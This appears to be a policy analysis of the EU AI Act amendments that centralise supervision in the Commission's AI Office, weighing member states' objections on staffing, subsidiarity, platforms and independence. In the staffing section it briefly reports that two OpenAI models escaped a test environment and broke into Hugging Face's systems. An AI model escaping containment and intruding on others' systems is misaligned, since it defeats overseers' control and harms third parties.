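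The Commission had proposed to "organise and carry out" the tests itself or to hand them to notified bodies. Spain objected that the Commission's independence as a market supervisor could suffer if it also certified the systems. A supervisor that had approved a product might be slow to admit later that the product broke the rules. Spain wanted proof that the Commission met the same requirements as a notified body, and asked for clearer terms on outsourcing to avoid favouring particular bodies. It added that the issue was not a red line.

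The final law requires the Commission to give the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. Commission staff will therefore not run the tests, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the notified body acts "on behalf of the Commission", which can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly. If the AI Office later took action against a certified system, it would be questioning an assessment made in the Commission's name. The article also leaves open how the Commission should choose among notified bodies.

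Austria raised a further problem involving biometric systems for police and immigration authorities. Article 43 requires the market surveillance authority to act as the notified body for these systems, and Austria concluded that this authority would be the AI Office. The final law does not specify how that rule fits with the duty to use outside bodies.

### What the first cases can concern

Until the high-risk duties apply, cases under these powers will mostly concern banned practices and transparency. Providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. This transparency duty took full effect on 2 December 2026, when a grace period ended for systems on the market before August.

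The four-month deadline for answering national authorities has also only just begun to matter. The first requests could be made on 2 August 2026, and answers to those were due by 2 December. Outsiders might not learn of such requests or of the investigations that follow. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties and name the companies, but the law does not require it to announce that it has opened a case.

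## Arguments for and against central supervision

The Commission argued that a supervisor at EU level would judge a model and the systems built on it together, make better use of scarce experts, apply the rules in the same way everywhere, fit the Commission's existing oversight of large platforms, and relieve national authorities. The most detailed replies came from governments, in the Council of the EU's February 2026 collection of written comments. The governments were commenting on a Council draft, not voting on it. Germany and Estonia called their comments preliminary, and France reserved its position while it studied the article.

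Most of the critics wanted to limit central supervision rather than stop it. Germany supported it for very large platforms and for developers of the most powerful models. Poland acknowledged its technical and organisational advantages but listed many concerns. Spain did not object to the paragraph on the AI Office's competence. Sweden supported particular additions in the Council draft, such as the duty to notify national authorities before restricting a system in their market. Slovakia welcomed the larger role that the draft gave those authorities, but wanted them to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the AI Office to ask. The final law partly allows this by giving them the right to request an investigation. Austria came closest to rejecting central supervision altogether.

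### Judging the model and the system together

In the financial statement attached to its proposal, the European Commission argued that the AI Office's work on general-purpose models would help it understand the risks of systems that the same companies built on them. In slides for national delegates in November 2025, the Commission added that the change would reduce information exchange between the two levels of supervision. It also pointed to the development of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. An agent's behaviour depends on its model and on the tools and permissions that the product gives it, so a supervisor who sees only the model or only the product may miss the cause of a fault.

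Germany objected that the same-provider rule was arbitrary because it depended on who had developed the model, not on how risky the system was. For example, a model's developer and an unrelated company might each sell a program that uses the model to rank job applicants. The AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the other company, even though the risk to applicants is the same.

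Germany was right that the rule does not follow risk. The Commission's argument applies to both programs, since a fault in the model can affect either. The better defence of the rule is that, when one company makes both the model and the system, a single supervisor can get all the evidence from it and order it to correct whichever is at fault.

Germany preferred to limit central supervision to systems from developers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. This would have left more systems with national authorities, but it would not have removed the arbitrariness. If the model in the example belonged to that category, the two hiring programs would still have different supervisors.

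Germany and Poland both expected the AI Office to supervise a growing share of the market. Germany thought companies in more sectors would develop their own general-purpose models, while Poland thought a few model developers might come to dominate, which could move most AI supervision to the EU.

### Expertise and staff

In its November slides, the European Commission listed a "lack of technical experts" among the problems to solve. In its presentation *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (1 December 2025), it argued that the AI Office had already built up the expertise needed for the growing number of systems based on general-purpose models.

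The Netherlands replied that the AI Office would sometimes lack expertise in the field where a system was used. An official who understands language models may not know how a bank assesses borrowers or how a court prepares a case. Legislators largely accepted this point for finance and the administration of justice, which the final law exempts from the same-provider rule. The law does not exempt hiring or education, so the AI Office will need knowledge of those fields by December 2027, when the strict duties for systems used in them begin.

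The Commission estimated that the new tasks required 53 full-time posts. It planned to fill 15 by moving AI Office staff, although it said the existing staff were already fully occupied, and 38 with additional people. Of the 15, it described five as having legal and procedural skills, three as staff for a "sandbox", where companies can test AI systems under supervision, and two as IT and administrative staff, but gave no profile for the other five. Most of the technical experts would therefore probably have to be new, which weakens the claim that the AI Office already had the necessary expertise.

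Only five of the 53 posts were for officials. In its cost estimate, the Commission assumed that the rest would go to 43 contract staff and five experts on loan from the member states, which were themselves short of specialists. It put the cost at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. It planned to find most of the money within the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology, partly by moving funds from the programme's AI budget.

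The estimate dates from November 2025 and does not exactly match the final law. Lawmakers reduced the workload by exempting more systems and assigning pre-sale tests to outside bodies. They increased it by including companies in the same undertaking and requiring answers to national authorities within four months.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people. This shows how few people have the expertise that the Commission wanted to share, although a figure for one unit does not show how many of the 53 posts the Office had filled. The article appeared five days before the Commission gained powers to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models and to evaluate those models. OpenAI had just confirmed that two of its models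 had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the same specialists also have to help examine chatbots and hiring programs, one such incident could delay their other work.

A staff shortage does more harm when a supervisor has exclusive competence. The Netherlands warned that nobody could step in if the AI Office declined a case, and the final law does not solve this problem. The Office's staff should be under less pressure until December 2027, because some of the most demanding work the Commission described, such as examining source code, concerns high-risk systems, whose rules do not apply before then.

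### Relief for national authorities

The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation of 15 December, estimates that the member states would together need 117 full-time posts to do the same supervision themselves. With 53 posts at the AI Office, central supervision would save 64. The 117 posts, just over four per country, represent future need rather than existing staff. The Commission also assured delegates that staff already allocated would still be needed, because national authorities would continue to supervise other AI systems. Central supervision would therefore mainly spare governments from hiring more people.

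Germany accepted that the proposal might reduce the burden on national authorities. Sweden was less sure, because those authorities would also have to help the AI Office. It asked whether the Office's requests would take priority over national plans, and objected to any duty for an authority to act outside its normal powers or use them for a different purpose. The Commission's slides included no estimate of the time national staff would spend on such requests, so the net saving could be smaller than 64 posts.

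### Uniform rules and subsidiarity

A company that sells a chatbot throughout the EU might have to deal with several national authorities that interpret the same rule differently. The Commission argued that a single supervisor would prevent conflicting decisions and spare companies duplicate procedures. This argument is good when the product is identical in every country.

However, only companies under the AI Office's supervision get this benefit. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model still answers to national authorities, even if it competes directly with the model's developer. The AI Office could interpret a transparency rule differently for the developer than a national authority does for the start-up. Germany also warned that the same-provider rule would fragment oversight.

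Estonia doubted that giving the AI Office exclusive competence was compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. It asked why national authorities would be insufficient, and noted that the AI Office's exclusive competence would apply whatever the risk and whether or not a case crossed borders. Poland also asked the Commission to respect subsidiarity.

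The proposal barely addresses Estonia's argument. In the paragraph on subsidiarity, the European Commission wrote only that the AI Act is an EU law and so must be changed at EU level. That explains who may amend the Act, but not who should supervise AI systems. The Commission makes a better argument in the financial statement, where it says that diverging national decisions could fragment the EU's single market. This argument is convincing for ChatGPT but weak for a system sold in only one country.

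Estonia's proposal to limit central supervision to cross-border cases would have caused its own disputes, since people can use almost any online service from another country. The Court of Justice could still examine whether the law respects subsidiarity, but a challenge would probably fail because the Court usually gives lawmakers wide discretion on this question.

Estonia also complained that the draft centralised supervision without coordination mechanisms. This objection was weaker, because the AI Act already contained procedures for cooperation and the Council draft added duties to inform national authorities. The Commission compared the help it expected from these authorities with the help they give in its competition inspections. But competition law also lets national authorities bring their own cases under the same EU rules, as long as the Commission has not opened one. Article 75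 provides for similar assistance but does not give them a similar enforcement power.

### Platforms and the country of origin

The Commission based the platform rule on its existing powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA). If the Commission supervised both a platform and its built-in AI systems, it could apply the DSA and the AI Act consistently. The proposal also called for authorities to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, which is easier when one institution handles both cases. However, the Commission generally needs the company's agreement to use information from one procedure in the other, which limits the gain from central supervision.

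Ireland wanted to wait until there had been time to judge whether the DSA's division of powers had worked. It also defended the country-of-origin principle, under which an online company answers mainly to the authorities of the member state where it is established. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authorities had more influence to lose than those of most other member states.

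Ireland gave the example of the AI Act's transparency duties for deployers, which include disclosing deepfakes. It argued that these duties were closely related to rules on transparent advertising, including political advertising, which national regulators help to enforce. The final law partly meets this concern, because national authorities still supervise platforms that are only deployers.

The Commission presented its experience with the DSA as a reason for central supervision, writing that it had taken action against several platforms and had developed guidance with national authorities. This shows that the Commission was active, but not that its supervision worked better than national supervision would have. Ireland therefore had good reason to ask for an assessment first. However, a drawback of waiting was that national authorities would meanwhile have started to supervise AI systems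 on platforms that the Commission already oversaw.

Ireland proposed that the AI Office act only if the home country had not, and presented this as closer to the DSA. However, the proposal reversed the DSA's order of priority by putting the home authority first. Under the DSA, where both levels can enforce a duty against a very large platform, the home authority may act only if the Commission has not opened a case on the same infringement.

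### Independence from politics

Austria argued that a supervisor learns a great deal about the internal processes and data of the organisations it examines. In fields such as policing, migration and the courts, Austria wanted safeguards to stop anyone else in the chain of command from using that access to interfere. It thought an EU authority could not provide these safeguards, especially one that was not independent of political functions. Poland was similarly concerned that the Commission might gain access to sensitive data on millions of people through AI systems in public institutions.

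The Commission had already answered a question about independence in its presentation of 15 December. It told delegates that the AI Office did not need to become a separate agency, since the Commission also enforces competition law and other digital laws. It added that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one itself, so the independence requirements for those authorities do not apply to it.

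The second answer may be correct in law, but it does not address Austria's concern. If national supervisors need independence because of the access they have, a body with the same access needs it too. The comparison with competition law is more persuasive, because the Commission has repeatedly used that law to fine powerful technology companies. But the Commission also promotes the use of AI and negotiates trade agreements with countries where many providers are based, so its enforcement decisions may conflict with its other aims.

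The AI Office is not independent of the Commission. The final law's exceptions for police, border authorities and the administration of justice reduce this problem where Austria considered it most serious, but the concern remains for everything else the Office supervises.

Austria defended national enforcement of the Act's bans by arguing that market surveillance relies on weighing risks, whereas some fundamental rights need protection however unlikely the harm is. This is a reasonable criticism of market surveillance but a poor argument against the AI Office in particular, because national market surveillance authorities work within the same framework.

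### No impact assessment

The Commission called the amendments technical and said there were no policy options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared" in an impact assessment. But the governments' comments suggest that it could have compared the alternatives from Estonia, Germany and Ireland for cost, speed and legal certainty.

The word "technical" is also hard to reconcile with the proposal's financial statement, which refers to a "vast range of AI systems" and a significant increase in the number under the AI Office's supervision. Sweden commented that some changes in the Council draft would normally require a careful impact assessment, especially those affecting national authorities.

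The Commission provided a supporting analysis of the reasons for the amendments, stakeholders' views and expected savings. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for the whole proposal, so this estimate does not show the value of central supervision alone.

The public consultations do not show how much support central supervision had. Besides the call for evidence, three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses and a panel of small and medium-sized companies drew 106. In the proposal, the Commission reported broad agreement that the digital rules should be simpler to apply and more coherent, with some disagreement about more specific measures. It did not report how many respondents wanted a central supervisor. All respondents answered before the Commission published the new wording of Article 75.

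EU advisory bodies gave their formal opinions late in the process. In the final law, the European Parliament and Council cite an opinion of 18 March 2026 from the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society. By then, national ambassadors had already approved the Council's position. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, gave its opinion on 7 May, the day of the provisional deal.

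The Commission plans to review the new arrangements in August 2029, together with the rest of the AI Act. It proposed to measure progress by the number of AI systems the AI Office supervises and the number of providers that ask to use its sandbox. Neither number would measure whether the AI Office finds and corrects more faults than national authorities would have.
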